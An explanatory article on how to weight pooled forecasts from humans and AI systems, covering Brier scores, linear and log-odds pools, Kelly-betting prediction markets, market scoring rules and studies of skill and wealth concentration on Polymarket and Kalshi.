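# Weighting judgments by stake, track record or reasoning when humans and AI systems are pooled

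## What does it mean to weight a judgment?

Judgment aggregation is the problem of combining several opinions on one question into a single opinion. For example, a governor may have to base a decision on one probability that a hurricane will hit when three weather models produce three different ones. An aggregation rule is the procedure for combining the opinions, and a contributor's weight is their share of influence on the combined judgment. Equal weights are the natural default, but it is hard to say when some contributors deserve more weight than others, and how anyone could tell.

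The contributors now include AI systems. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, sets professional forecasters against AI "bots". Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was about 20 points. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced a similar result in July, that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. The choice of bots mattered in the Metaculus contest. A team of all 274 did much worse than the ten best, trailing the professionals by about 12 points. Selecting only those ten is a form of weighting, because it gives the other 264 a weight of zero.

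### Forecasts and scores

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that someone gives for how likely an event is. Suppose three people and two AI systems forecast whether a new bridge will open to traffic by the end of June. Ana says 0.60, Ben 0.70 and Carla 0.40, and the AI systems each give 0.80. The outcome can't prove any of these forecasts right or wrong. If the bridge opens, Carla did worse than Ben, but she gave it a 40% chance of opening.

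The best-known way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which Brier (1950) proposed for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its common form, the score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. If the bridge opens, Ben scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 on this question and Carla scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. If it stays shut, Ben scores 0.49 and Carla 0.16. Someone who answers 0.50 to every question scores exactly 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who adds nothing.

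Brier's original version added the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure compared with scoring one outcome. Some studies still use it. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart would have done best by saying 0.3 every time, which scores 0.42 on his scale, or 0.21 on the single-outcome scale. The ten real forecasts he listed scored 0.19, or about 0.095 on the single-outcome scale.

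The squaring addresses Brier's worry about forecasters "playing the system", or reporting the number that scores best instead of the number they believe. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) shows that this can easily happen under a scheme that sounds fair, which pays forecasters the probability they gave to whatever occurred. Suppose Ben believes 0.70. If he says so, he can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but if he claims to be certain, he can expect 0.70, so the scheme pays him to exaggerate. Under the Brier score, his expected penalty is 0.21 if he is honest and 0.30 if he claims certainty. In general, a forecaster who believes p and reports q has an expected penalty of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

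### Two ways to average

The simplest aggregation rule is the linear pool, the weighted average of the probabilities themselves:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is a forecast and each w is a weight. No weight is below zero, and the weights add to 1. With equal weights of one fifth, the bridge forecasts give (0.60 + 0.70 + 0.40 + 0.80 + 0.80) / 5 = 0.66. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, traces the method back to at least 1961.

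*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) gives an example of unequal weights. Three epidemiologists are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030, and the plain average is 50%. If the third does not work directly on polio, one might give the first two a weight of two fifths each and the third one fifth, which lowers the pooled probability to 46%. In the most extreme case, one person gets a weight of 1 and everyone else gets 0, a rule that Elkin and Pettigrew call dictatorial.

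The main rival is the log-odds pool, also called the logarithmic or geometric pool. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that figure. A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, while 0.80 has 1.39 and 0.20 has −1.39, and the scale runs on without limit as the probability nears 0 or 1. The rule averages the contributors' log-odds, using the weights, and turns the result back into a probability. For the bridge:

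- Ana, Ben and Carla have log-odds of 0.405, 0.847 and −0.405, and each AI system has 1.386.
- The average is 0.724, which means odds of about 2.06 to 1.
- The pooled probability is 2.06 / 3.06, or about 0.67.

The choice of pool hardly matters here (0.66 against 0.67) because none of the judgments is extreme, but it matters a great deal when one is. Neyman gives the example of a monster under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and found nothing, so she gives that bed 0.04% and splits the rest evenly between the other two. A second expert has looked under the second bed and does the same. Together they have almost located the monster, yet the linear pool gives the third bed only 49.98%, while the log-odds pool gives it about 94.6%.

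The reason lies in how evidence adds up. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, a person's log-odds after seeing some evidence equal their earlier log-odds plus an amount that measures how strongly the evidence points one way. If everyone started from the same place, an average of their log-odds is the opinion of somebody whose evidence had average strength. (Where contributors hold different pieces of evidence, one might want to add the pieces up, which is the case for extremizing, or moving the combined probability further from 0.5.)

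This sensitivity also lets one bad forecast distort the log-odds pool. If Carla, from carelessness or on purpose, says 0.001 instead of 0.40, the linear pool drops from 0.66 to 0.58, while the log-odds pool drops from 0.67 to 0.36. A forecast of exactly 0 would make the formula undefined or act as a veto, forcing the pool to 0.

Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no single pooling strategy suits every occasion, and theorems support this. With a linear pool, the group's probability for an event depends only on the probabilities its members gave that event, which makes the pool simple and hard to manipulate by adding other events to the list. With a log-odds pool, a group that agrees on what a new piece of evidence means reaches the same answer whether it pools before or after updating. A linear pool can guarantee this only if it gives one member all the weight.

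### Why averaging helps at all

Part of the benefit of pooling is arithmetic. If the bridge opens, the five contributors' Brier scores average 0.138, while the linear pool of 0.66 scores 0.116. If the bridge stays shut, the scores are 0.458 and 0.436. The pool's score is lower, and therefore better, by about 0.022 in both cases. This difference equals the variance of the five forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are. With equal weights, the linear pool can therefore never score worse than its members do on average. It can easily score worse than its best member, which is why people try to identify the better forecasters.

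The larger benefit depends on contributors making independent errors. Suppose each contributor typically misses the best available probability by 0.20, sometimes high and sometimes low, and their errors are independent. The high and low errors then tend to cancel, and the typical error of an equal-weight average is 0.20 divided by the square root of the number of contributors, or about 0.09 for five people and 0.02 for a hundred. If they all miss in the same direction for the same reason, the errors don't cancel, and the average of a hundred contributors is no more accurate than one contributor's judgment.

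### Three grounds for unequal weights

Whether weights should differ depends partly on what the combined number is for. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) distinguishes between representing a group fairly, which gives a strong case for equal weights, and tracking the truth, which calls for giving more competent members more weight. Nobody can directly observe competence on an open question, so a rule that aims at the truth has to use something observable in its place. The three main candidates are stake, track record and reasoning.

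One way to weight a judgment is by the money staked on it. A person who stakes a large sum on a forecast loses it if the forecast is wrong, so the stake is meant to reveal how confident they are and to keep idle opinions out. Prediction markets, whose prices can be read as probabilities, work this way. But a stake also depends on what a person can afford. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) point out in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* that an informed trader may lack the wealth to move the market, in which case the price never reflects what that trader knows.

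Track record, a contributor's scored accuracy on questions already resolved, is meant to indicate skill. Contributors need no wealth to be weighted this way, but they do need a history, and the method assumes that the old questions resemble the new one. Elkin and Pettigrew give an example in which even one resolved question counts. Daniel and Fang are equally expert on horses. Daniel thought it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race, and Fang thought it very unlikely. Both now learn that Sugar won, and both revise their forecasts for today's race. Elkin and Pettigrew think the two should no longer have equal weights, and the same result holds for the linear pool. For the pool to update properly on the news, each person's new weight must be proportional to their old weight times the probability they gave to what happened. If Daniel had said 0.8 and Fang 0.2, equal weights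 would become 0.8 and 0.2.

Competence also varies by subject, which the linear pool handles awkwardly. Dietrich and List note that one might want to give experts more weight on events within their own field, but that weights which change from event to event can produce impossible probabilities. Suppose Ana gets all the weight on whether the bridge opens in May and says 0.6, while Ben gets all the weight on whether it opens in June and says 0.7. The pooled probabilities add to 1.3, but their sum can't exceed 1 because the bridge can open only once.

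The last ground for weighting a judgment is the quality of the reasoning behind it. Reasoning is meant to show what a forecast is based on, which neither a stake nor a score can do. Carla's 0.40 might come from a gloomy temperament or from an inspection report that nobody else has read, and the others can check if she explains her reasoning. Dietrich and List observe that deliberation can remove differences in information and awareness between group members, so it may change their opinions before anyone pools them. Deliberation also takes time, and a persuasive speaker may be wrong.

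These choices may matter more than the choice between the two pools. In *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) recommends the log-odds pool as a default but thinks the weights make much more difference in practice than the pooling method. Sevilla did not yet have great recommendations for how to set them.

The five contributors to the bridge question differ on both of the grounds that reduce to a number:

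| Contributor | Forecast | Money (units) | Past Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.60 | 100 | 0.15 |
| Ben | 0.70 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Carla | 0.40 | 600 | 0.25 |
| First AI system | 0.80 | 100 | 0.15 |
| Second AI system | 0.80 | 100 | 0.15 |

Carla holds 60% of the money and has the worst record, no better than answering 0.50 every time. Weighting by money pulls the answer down towards her 0.40, while weighting by past scores pulls it up towards the AI systems' answers. The five opinions alone are not enough to determine which answer is best.

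### Four tests for a rule

The obvious test of a weighting rule is whether its combined forecasts get a low Brier score over many resolved questions. One bridge is not enough, because if it opens, whichever rule happened to give the highest probability will look best.

A rule should also resist manipulation. Contributors may want to move the pooled number toward one they do not believe, or to gain weight they have not earned. One of the easiest methods is the Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many contributors. The term comes from computer networks. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considered systems that guard against a bad machine by spreading work over several, a protection that fails if those machines are secretly one. Pooled forecasts have the same weakness. If Carla opens nine extra accounts and submits 0.40 from each, the pool grows to fourteen forecasts and its plain average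 falls from 0.66 to 0.49. Douceur argued that without a central authority to verify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

One defence is to require resources for each identity, but this does poorly on another test, resistance to concentrated wealth. Douceur proved that under such a requirement, an attacker with six times the resources of the weakest participant can present six identities. Suppose every account on the bridge question requires a deposit of 100 units, and Carla can afford six accounts while everyone else can afford one. The average of the ten forecasts is then 0.53. Lambert and colleagues instead use a betting scheme they call "sybilproof", in which payouts stay the same whether a person places one large wager or splits it among several names. This removes the gain from false names, but a rule that then weights opinions by the wagers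 still gives the rich more say.

Finally, a rule should stay sound when contributors share errors that nobody can see. *Forecast combinations* reports that when experts are overconfident and not very diverse, the linear pool may stay overconfident too. In the bridge example, if the two AI systems reached 0.80 separately, from different evidence, their agreement is good evidence. If they are copies of one model, the pool has counted one opinion twice, and counting it once would lower the plain average to 0.625. The person doing the pooling can't tell these cases apart from the two numbers alone.

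## How does a market weight opinions by money?

A prediction market sells contracts on future events. The simplest contract pays a fixed sum, such as $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, describe one from 2003 that paid $100 if Admiral John Poindexter, an official at the Pentagon's research agency, lost his post by the end of August. Early trades suggested a 40% chance. On July 31, news reports cited insiders who expected him to resign, and the price jumped to around $80. It fell back toward $50 during August, then closed at $96 on the day he announced that he would leave on August 29. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange for such contracts, handled more than $250 million in trades on the winner of the 2024 presidential election, according to Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political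 Prediction Markets*.

The price resembles a probability because each trader values the contract according to how likely they think the event is. If Ana thinks the bridge has a 0.60 chance of opening by the end of June, a contract that pays $1 if it does is worth $0.60 to her on average. At a price of $0.53, she expects to gain 7 cents by buying one. Carla, who puts the chance at 0.40, expects to gain 13 cents by selling one, which amounts to buying the opposite contract for $0.47. Buyers push the price up and sellers push it down until the two sides balance.

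This reasoning assumes that traders care only about their average gain. Wolfers and Zitzewitz think that is reasonable for small bets, but the assumption can fail when the event changes how much a trader needs the money. A farmer might overpay for a contract that pays out in a drought, because it works as insurance.

The price lies somewhere among the traders' opinions, and where it lies depends on how much each trader bets.

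### How much a Kelly bettor stakes

A trader who wanted the highest average winnings would bet everything whenever the price looked wrong. Over a long series of bets this is ruinous, because a single loss leaves nothing to bet with. Under the Kelly rule, named after John Kelly's 1956 paper, the trader instead bets the amount that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Each bet multiplies wealth by some factor, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so this means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth.

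Call the price m and the trader's own probability p. A trader who stakes a fraction f of their wealth gets 1/m contracts for each unit staked. If the event happens, their wealth grows by a factor of 1 − f + f/m. If it doesn't, they keep 1 − f. The Kelly bettor therefore chooses f to maximise

p ln(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

and setting the derivative to zero gives

f = (p − m) / (1 − m).

At a price of 0.53, the first AI system, which assigns a probability of 0.80, stakes 0.27/0.47 of its money, or about 57 of its 100 units. A trader whose probability p is below the price m bets on the other side and stakes (m − p)/m of their money. For Carla this is 0.13/0.53, or about a quarter of her 600 units.

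### Why the price is a weighted average

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out what price results when everyone bets this way. The derivation takes four steps:

1. A trader with wealth w and p above m stakes w(p − m)/(1 − m). Each contract costs m, so they buy w(p − m)/(m(1 − m)) contracts.
2. A trader with p below m stakes w(m − p)/m on the opposite contract, which costs 1 − m. They buy w(m − p)/(m(1 − m)) of those, which is the same expression with its sign reversed.
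3. Every contract needs someone on each side, so the two totals must match. This means that w(p − m), added up over all traders, comes to zero.
4. Solving for m gives the sum of every trader's w × p, divided by total wealth.

The price is therefore a linear pool in which each person's weight is their share of the money. For the bridge, the price is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.53. Equal weights would give 0.66. At a price of 0.53, the four optimists together want to buy about 313 contracts, and Carla wants to take the other side of the same number.

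Splitting money among false names adds no weight under this rule, because only the total counts. But copies of an AI system add weight if each brings additional money.

### What happens to the money afterwards

Substituting the Kelly stake into the formulas for wealth shows that a trader's wealth is multiplied by p/m, their own probability divided by the price, if the event happens, and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. These factors apply to both buyers and sellers.

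| Trader | Forecast | Before | If the bridge opens | If it stays shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.60 | 100 | 113 | 85 |
| Ben | 0.70 | 100 | 132 | 64 |
| Carla | 0.40 | 600 | 453 | 766 |
| Each AI system | 0.80 | 100 | 151 | 43 |

Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is Bayes' law. Each trader's share of the money serves as the prior probability that theirs is the right forecast to follow. Multiplying that prior by the probability the trader gave to what happened, then dividing by the weighted average of everyone's probabilities, which is the price, gives the trader's new share. Elkin and Pettigrew's horse-racing example called for the same revision of weights, and a market of Kelly bettors carries it out without anyone tracking their accuracy.

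Suppose the bridge opens and the same five people give the same forecasts for a second bridge. The price is now 0.58, because money has moved from Carla to the others. If the first bridge had stayed shut, the price would be 0.47. In a simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave 100 traders equal wealth and random beliefs between 0 and 1, then had them bet 150 times on an event with a true probability of 0.5. The traders never changed their beliefs, yet the price closely followed how often the event had occurred so far.

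### How close the market comes to its best trader

The same paper proves a limit on how badly such a market can do. It measures accuracy by log loss, which is ln(1/probability given to what happened), summed over all questions. Lower is better, and a forecast of 0.50 costs 0.69 whatever the outcome. For every trader,

market's total loss ≤ trader's total loss + ln(1/trader's starting share of the money).

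After any number of questions, a trader's share of the money equals their starting share times e raised to the power (market's loss − trader's loss). A share can't exceed 1, so taking logarithms proves the inequality for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary.

If Ana turns out to be the best forecaster, the market's total loss will exceed hers by at most ln 10, or 2.30. If all five had started with equal money, the limit would have been ln 5, or 1.61. If the best forecaster started with only a millionth of the money, it would be 13.8, about the total loss from twenty forecasts of 0.50. The limit doesn't grow with the number of questions, so an excess of 2.30 is trivial over a thousand questions. Over four questions, it could average 0.58 per question, close to the 0.69 loss from a single forecast of 0.50.

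A stake therefore comes to reflect a track record only through repeated betting. On the first question, the weights depend entirely on the money people brought, and Carla may have inherited hers. Her poor record has no effect on the price. One outcome is also weak evidence of skill, yet if the bridge stays shut, she will hold 77% of the money. Betting also can't remove a mistake that every trader shares, since it only moves money between them.

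Traders can also gain weight in a market through a run of luck. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026), a review, discusses a model by Bouchaud and Farmer in which traders never stop disagreeing. Bold bets that happen to win make a few traders extremely rich for a time, and the wealth-weighted price moves well away from the plain average of beliefs. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality* (2026) corrected the model's figures and found even more inequality, with median wealth at about 0.5% of the average instead of the 39% first reported. The model sets the true probability equal to the traders' plain average belief, so weighting by wealth can only make the price less accurate. Real markets need not work that way, but the model gives a reason not to treat every fortune as proof of good judgment.

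### When traders don't follow the Kelly rule

The wealth-weighted average depends on the strong assumptions that traders ignore their own effect on the price and learn nothing from the price about what other people know. The first is hard to believe of someone with 60% of the money.

Beygelzimer and colleagues relax the second assumption by considering traders who stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, as many gamblers do to avoid large swings. Staking half is equivalent to moving one's belief halfway to the market price and then staking the full amount. A trader's weight becomes their wealth times the fraction they use, so cautious traders have less influence whether or not they are well informed. If Carla alone bets at half the Kelly amount, her 600 units count as 300 and the bridge price rises from 0.53 to 0.59.

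Traders may instead have constant absolute risk aversion, which means that getting richer does not change how many contracts they want. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the price is then a weighted geometric average, the log-odds pool of the previous section. The weights depend on each trader's tolerance for risk, not on wealth. If all five traders tolerate risk equally, the bridge price is 0.67.

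In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), the economist Charles Manski raised the best-known objection to reading prices as average beliefs. Unlike a Kelly bettor, each trader in his model has a fixed budget and puts all of it on whichever side looks profitable. Suppose a share S of the money belongs to people whose probability is above the price m. They buy S/m contracts, and the others buy (1 − S)/(1 − m) of the opposite kind. The two quantities must be equal for the market to clear, which happens only if S equals m. A price of 0.75 then means that 75% of the money belongs to people who think the event is more than 75% likely, but it doesn't show how far above 75% their probabilities are.

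Manski applied this to a contract that paid out if Saddam Hussein lost power in Iraq by June 2003, which traded at 0.75 in October 2002. The average belief behind that price could have been as low as 0.56, if a quarter of traders thought his fall impossible and the rest were just above 0.75. It could have been as high as 0.94, if three-quarters were certain of it and the rest were just below 0.75. For any price m, the average lies between m² and 2m − m², a range that is widest when the price is 0.50. These bounds assume that rich and poor traders hold similar beliefs. Where they don't, Manski says, the bounds apply to the average belief per dollar instead of per person.

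On the bridge question, all-in betting gives a price of exactly 0.40. The four optimists spend their 400 units on 1,000 contracts that the bridge will open, at 0.40 each, and Carla spends her 600 units on 1,000 of the opposite contract, at 0.60 each. Carla thinks 0.40 is fair, so she is just willing to take the bet, and the market price equals her forecast. With equal budgets the price would be 0.60, which is Ana's forecast.

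*Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) connects this kind of betting to voting. If all traders have the same budget and bet all of it, the price ends above 0.50 when most of them think the event more likely than not, just as in a majority vote. Their confidence doesn't affect which side wins, but in a market of Kelly bettors it does, because confident traders stake more.

Manski had suggested that his assumptions might be a best case for prediction markets. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied that these assumptions were extreme and were the worst case. People who dislike risk stake more as the price moves further from their belief, so strong disagreement counts for more than weak disagreement. With Kelly-like preferences, the price equals the average belief, or the wealth-weighted average if wealth and belief are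 correlated. They then simulated traders with other attitudes to risk. When beliefs covered a range of 10 percentage points, the price was usually within about one point of the average. The gap grew when beliefs were more spread out and when the price was close to 0 or 1.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also looked for evidence outside the simulations. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on President Bush's re-election cost $0.55, while 62% of people in polls thought he was more likely to win. They tried many combinations of risk attitudes and belief patterns that fit both numbers, and the average belief was always between 0.54 and 0.59. In a free football forecasting contest with about 1,300 players per game, the players' average forecasts were close to real-money market prices on the same games. A weakness of both comparisons is that the people whose beliefs were measured weren't the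 traders who set the price.

The reply works for markets where opinions are fairly close together. It works less well for the bridge market, where beliefs run from 0.40 to 0.80 and most of the money is at one end. The price there could be 0.40, 0.53 or 0.67, depending only on how people bet. Crane and Strumpf still note that the link between price and belief depends on how beliefs and stakes are distributed, and adopt the dollar-weighted average as a benchmark.

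How much this matters depends on what the price is used for. The Marginal Revolution blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's paper "something of a red herring" because supporters of these markets had claimed that prices predict events well, not that they equal any group's average belief. That claim can be tested directly. But Manski's objection is harder to dismiss for someone who wants to know whose opinions went into a price.

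### Trading without a partner

All these traders need someone to take the other side of their bets, and on an obscure question there may be nobody. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, describes a case where one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they themselves know nothing about it. An ordinary market can't extract that person's information, because nobody will trade with them. Even when several people are informed, a careful trader should wonder what a willing partner knows that the trader doesn't.

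Hanson's solution was to have a sponsor fund a market that always has a current forecast, which anyone may replace with their own. When the outcome is known, each person receives a score for the forecast they made and pays the score of the one they replaced. Under the logarithmic version, someone who changed the probability of the actual outcome from r to s earns b ln(s/r), where b is a number the sponsor sets in advance, so they gain if they raised that probability and lose if they lowered it.

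In practice people trade shares with a computer program, which comes to the same thing. The program is always willing to trade, at a price that depends on how many shares it has sold. If Y is the number of "yes" shares sold so far and N the number of "no" shares, the price of a "yes" share that pays 1 is

e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)).

The Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments run by a US intelligence agency, used this design with play money. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Crowd Prediction Systems* that its shares paid $100 and that b was 250. A new question started at a price of $50. If someone then bought 100 "yes" shares, Y/b became 0.4, and since e^0.4 is about 1.49, the new price was 1.49/2.49 of $100, or $59.87. Because the price rose during the purchase, the buyer paid about $55 a share on average, or roughly $5,500 in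 total, which was more than half of the $10,000 each trader started with.

The liquidity parameter, b, sets how far a trade moves the price. The log-odds of the price equal (Y − N)/b, so with b at 250, buying 100 shares always adds 0.4 to the log-odds. The same purchase would take the price from $50 to $88 with b at 50, but only to $51 with b at 2,500. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) calls choosing b "more art than science". If b is too small, trading a few shares makes the price swing wildly, and if it is too large, even heavy trading hardly moves the price.

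A larger b also costs the sponsor more. Hanson (2007) shows in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that each trader in effect pays off the one before, so the sponsor's bill depends only on the first and last forecasts. On a yes/no question that starts at 0.50, the sponsor loses the most when traders end up certain of the right answer. That loss is b ln(1/0.5), or b ln 2. With b at 250 and shares that pay $1, it is about $173, however many people trade. This loss pays for information and gives traders as a group something to win, which Chen and Pennock point out makes it rational for them to take part.

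Money still limits how much each opinion counts, because a trader stops moving the price when the risk becomes too great or the money runs out. Suppose the bridge question runs on this system with b at 250 and shares that pay one unit, and that Carla has moved the price to 0.40. An AI system would have to risk about 275 units to raise the price to 0.80. It has only 100, which is enough to reach about 0.60, and Carla can push the price back to 0.40 by risking about 100 of her 600 units.

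## Does it matter if a few traders hold most of the money?

Carla's 60% share of the money would be plausible on a real exchange. Crane and Strumpf found that 0.2% of users accounted for 79% of the dollar volume in Kalshi's 2024 election markets. For the 2026 congressional races, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective calculated in *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) that 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of the volume. (A wallet is an account on an exchange, such as Polymarket, that records its trades on a public blockchain.) Volume counts a dollar again each time someone trades it, so it doesn't measure wealth, but it gives a rough idea of whose money moves the price.

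A trader can become rich in a market by betting accurately or can arrive with money made elsewhere. Only the first is evidence of skill, but both kinds of money get the same weight in a wealth-weighted price. If Carla had started with a tenth of the money and grown her share to six-tenths through Kelly betting, her total log loss would have to be ln 6, or 1.79, lower than the market's, which is a respectable record. Her actual Brier score of 0.25 suggests that her money came from elsewhere.

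Traders who bring in money from outside may still be well informed, though. In Siemroth's theory, richer traders have more reason to become informed because they can bet more on what they learn. At a price of 0.53, a Kelly bettor with 100 units who learned that the bridge's true chance was 0.80 could expect to make about 29 units. With 600 units, the expected gain is about 176, if the bet doesn't move the price. An engineering report that costs 50 units is therefore worth buying only for the richer trader. Whether richer traders actually buy such reports is an empirical question.

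### Separating skill from luck

In *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (April 2026), Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung tried to identify traders whose profits came from skill rather than luck. Their data covered 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. According to Nechepurenko's *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), they kept the events, prices, sizes and timing of each account's trades but chose at random, 10,000 times, whether the account had bought or sold. They called an account skilled if its real profit beat more than 95% of the random versions. They switched the direction of all an account's trades on one event together, because a bet on Trump and a bet against Harris are nearly the same bet.

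For example, someone who bets equal sums at even odds on ten events would need at least nine wins to pass. A person guessing at random wins eight or more about 5.5% of the time, so eight wins would just miss. Random guessing produces nine or more wins only 1.1% of the time.

About 3.14% of accounts, or 54,477, passed the test. Market makers, who post standing offers to buy and sell, made up another 0.1%. Together, these two groups took more than 30% of all gains. Another 29% of accounts made money without passing the test, and these "lucky winners" took most of the remaining gains. The other two-thirds or so of accounts lost money.

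The 3.14% figure is weak evidence on its own, since a 5% threshold can let through up to one guesser in twenty. Persistence is better evidence. The researchers classified accounts using some of the events, then tested them on events they had held back. Of the accounts that passed the first test, 44% passed again, compared with roughly 10% in published studies of mutual-fund managers. Luck alone would produce about 5% at most. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gómez-Cram writes that these accounts generate most of the movement of prices toward the truth, while the majority of accounts supply most of the trading without improving accuracy.

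This supports giving some traders more weight, but it is weaker support for using money to identify them. Most of the gains went to accounts whose profits could be due to chance. According to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*, only 12% of the most profitable accounts were skilled, and about 60% of the lucky winners later lost money. A large balance on Polymarket is therefore a poor sign of skill unless one also knows how many separate bets produced it.

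Traders can also profit for reasons other than good forecasting. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, found that successful Polymarket traders tend to post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accept whatever price is available. They also warn that the modest month-to-month persistence in traders' results may reflect which accounts stay in the sample. A paper summarised in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* found that, across 222 million trades, small traders lost money even though they picked the winner more than half the time, while automated traders who were right about half the time made very large profits by trading at better prices.

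*Whether Is Not When* (2026) found even less forecasting skill in a narrower test. It separated Polymarket profits from betting on whether an event would happen from profits from betting on when. It estimated that 1.4% to 3.8% of the accounts tested had real skill at timing, and that almost none had skill at predicting whether an event would happen. The skilled accounts' trades also didn't reveal the date of an event before prices did. The test used only sets of contracts on the same event with different deadlines, so the results don't contradict the finding for Polymarket as a whole. But they make it hard to believe in a general forecasting talent that money reliably indicates.

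Nechepurenko raises a related problem. Sports, politics and cryptocurrency make up about 89% of Polymarket's volume, and skill at predicting one may have nothing to do with skill at predicting another. A trader who gets rich by reading basketball injury reports quickly can bet the winnings on an election, where the market gives that money the same weight as anyone else's.

### What the losing traders contribute

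Even if a small minority sets the price, the market may still need everyone else, because somebody has to lose the money that skilled traders win. On an exchange without a sponsor like Hanson's, poor forecasters lose it, and their losses pay for the information. Gómez-Cram says that the majority's losses fund the informed minority, and a similar subsidy exists on Kalshi. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026), a study of 41.6 million trades, bettors bought "yes" too often in markets that mostly ended in "no". Market makers profited from this mistake, which covered their losses to better-informed traders and let them keep offering reasonable prices.

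Brown and Yang, in *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, studied a natural experiment in tennis betting. Every other year, the annual Queen's Club championships clash with a major football tournament that draws bettors away. Tennis betting prices are significantly less informative in those years. The study can't show whether the missing bettors were informed or just gave informed bettors someone to bet against. Either way, a market might get worse if only its regular experts remained.

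Having more traders doesn't always help. *When are prediction market prices most informative?* (2018) examined US election prices on Intrade, an earlier exchange, around the release of opinion polls. New polls brought a rush of inexperienced traders, and prices became less efficient until more experienced traders arrived some hours later.

The skilled 3% still amounts to 54,477 accounts. They may belong to fewer people, but the group is far larger than the expert panels that a market usually competes with. If these traders know different things, their errors can still cancel. The study supports the claim that most traders add little information, but it doesn't establish how many different opinions a good price needs.

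### An unrepresentative crowd

During the 2024 US presidential campaign, critics argued that prices in election markets reflected the views of the young men who traded in them. Crane and Strumpf tested this with Kalshi's trading records. The critics were right about who was trading. 86% of the traders were male, and just over half were under 30, an age group that makes up about 20% of voting-age citizens.

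The prices still did well. Over the last month of the campaign, the four large markets without tight betting limits had average Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185 on the national race (lower is better). Three leading poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252, about the same as answering 0.50 every day. In all seven battleground states, Kalshi also beat both models that made state forecasts. But the national race had only one outcome, and the markets scored better because they gave Trump a higher chance and he won. Battleground results tend to move together, so they don't amount to seven more independent trials. In 24 House districts, where Kalshi's markets attracted only $236,000 in total, a poll-based model beat Kalshi, 0.192 to 0.241.

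The records of who bet on what are more informative than the scores. Crane and Strumpf argue that an unrepresentative crowd distorts the price only if two conditions hold when traders are weighted by money rather than headcount. The traders must differ from the electorate, and their forecasts must depend on those differences. Kalshi easily met the first condition. Its dollars came from places that had voted only 28% Republican, so the price should have favoured Harris if people had simply bet on their own side.

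People who traded once did seem to bet on the candidate they wanted to win, with 73% of their money on Harris, though they may also have liked the larger payout on the less favoured candidate. They lost 56 cents per dollar traded. Users with more than 100 trades supplied 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets, weighted by money, had no relation to the politics of their home areas. Concentration helped here because it gave little weight to the people most likely to bet on the candidate they preferred.

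There are two reasons for caution. First, most of the heavy traders' money came from people who bet on both sides of a contract, and a partisan gap of about 5 percentage points remained among heavy traders who took one side. Second, frequent trading doesn't by itself show skill. According to Pew Research Center, the typical Polymarket user with at least 1,000 trades in a six-week period lost around $140.

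### Errors that betting leaves in place

Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes a study of about a million resolved questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and the play-money site Manifold. Overall, the forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events given a p% chance happened about p% of the time. The study also found systematic errors in some important areas, which good overall calibration can easily hide.

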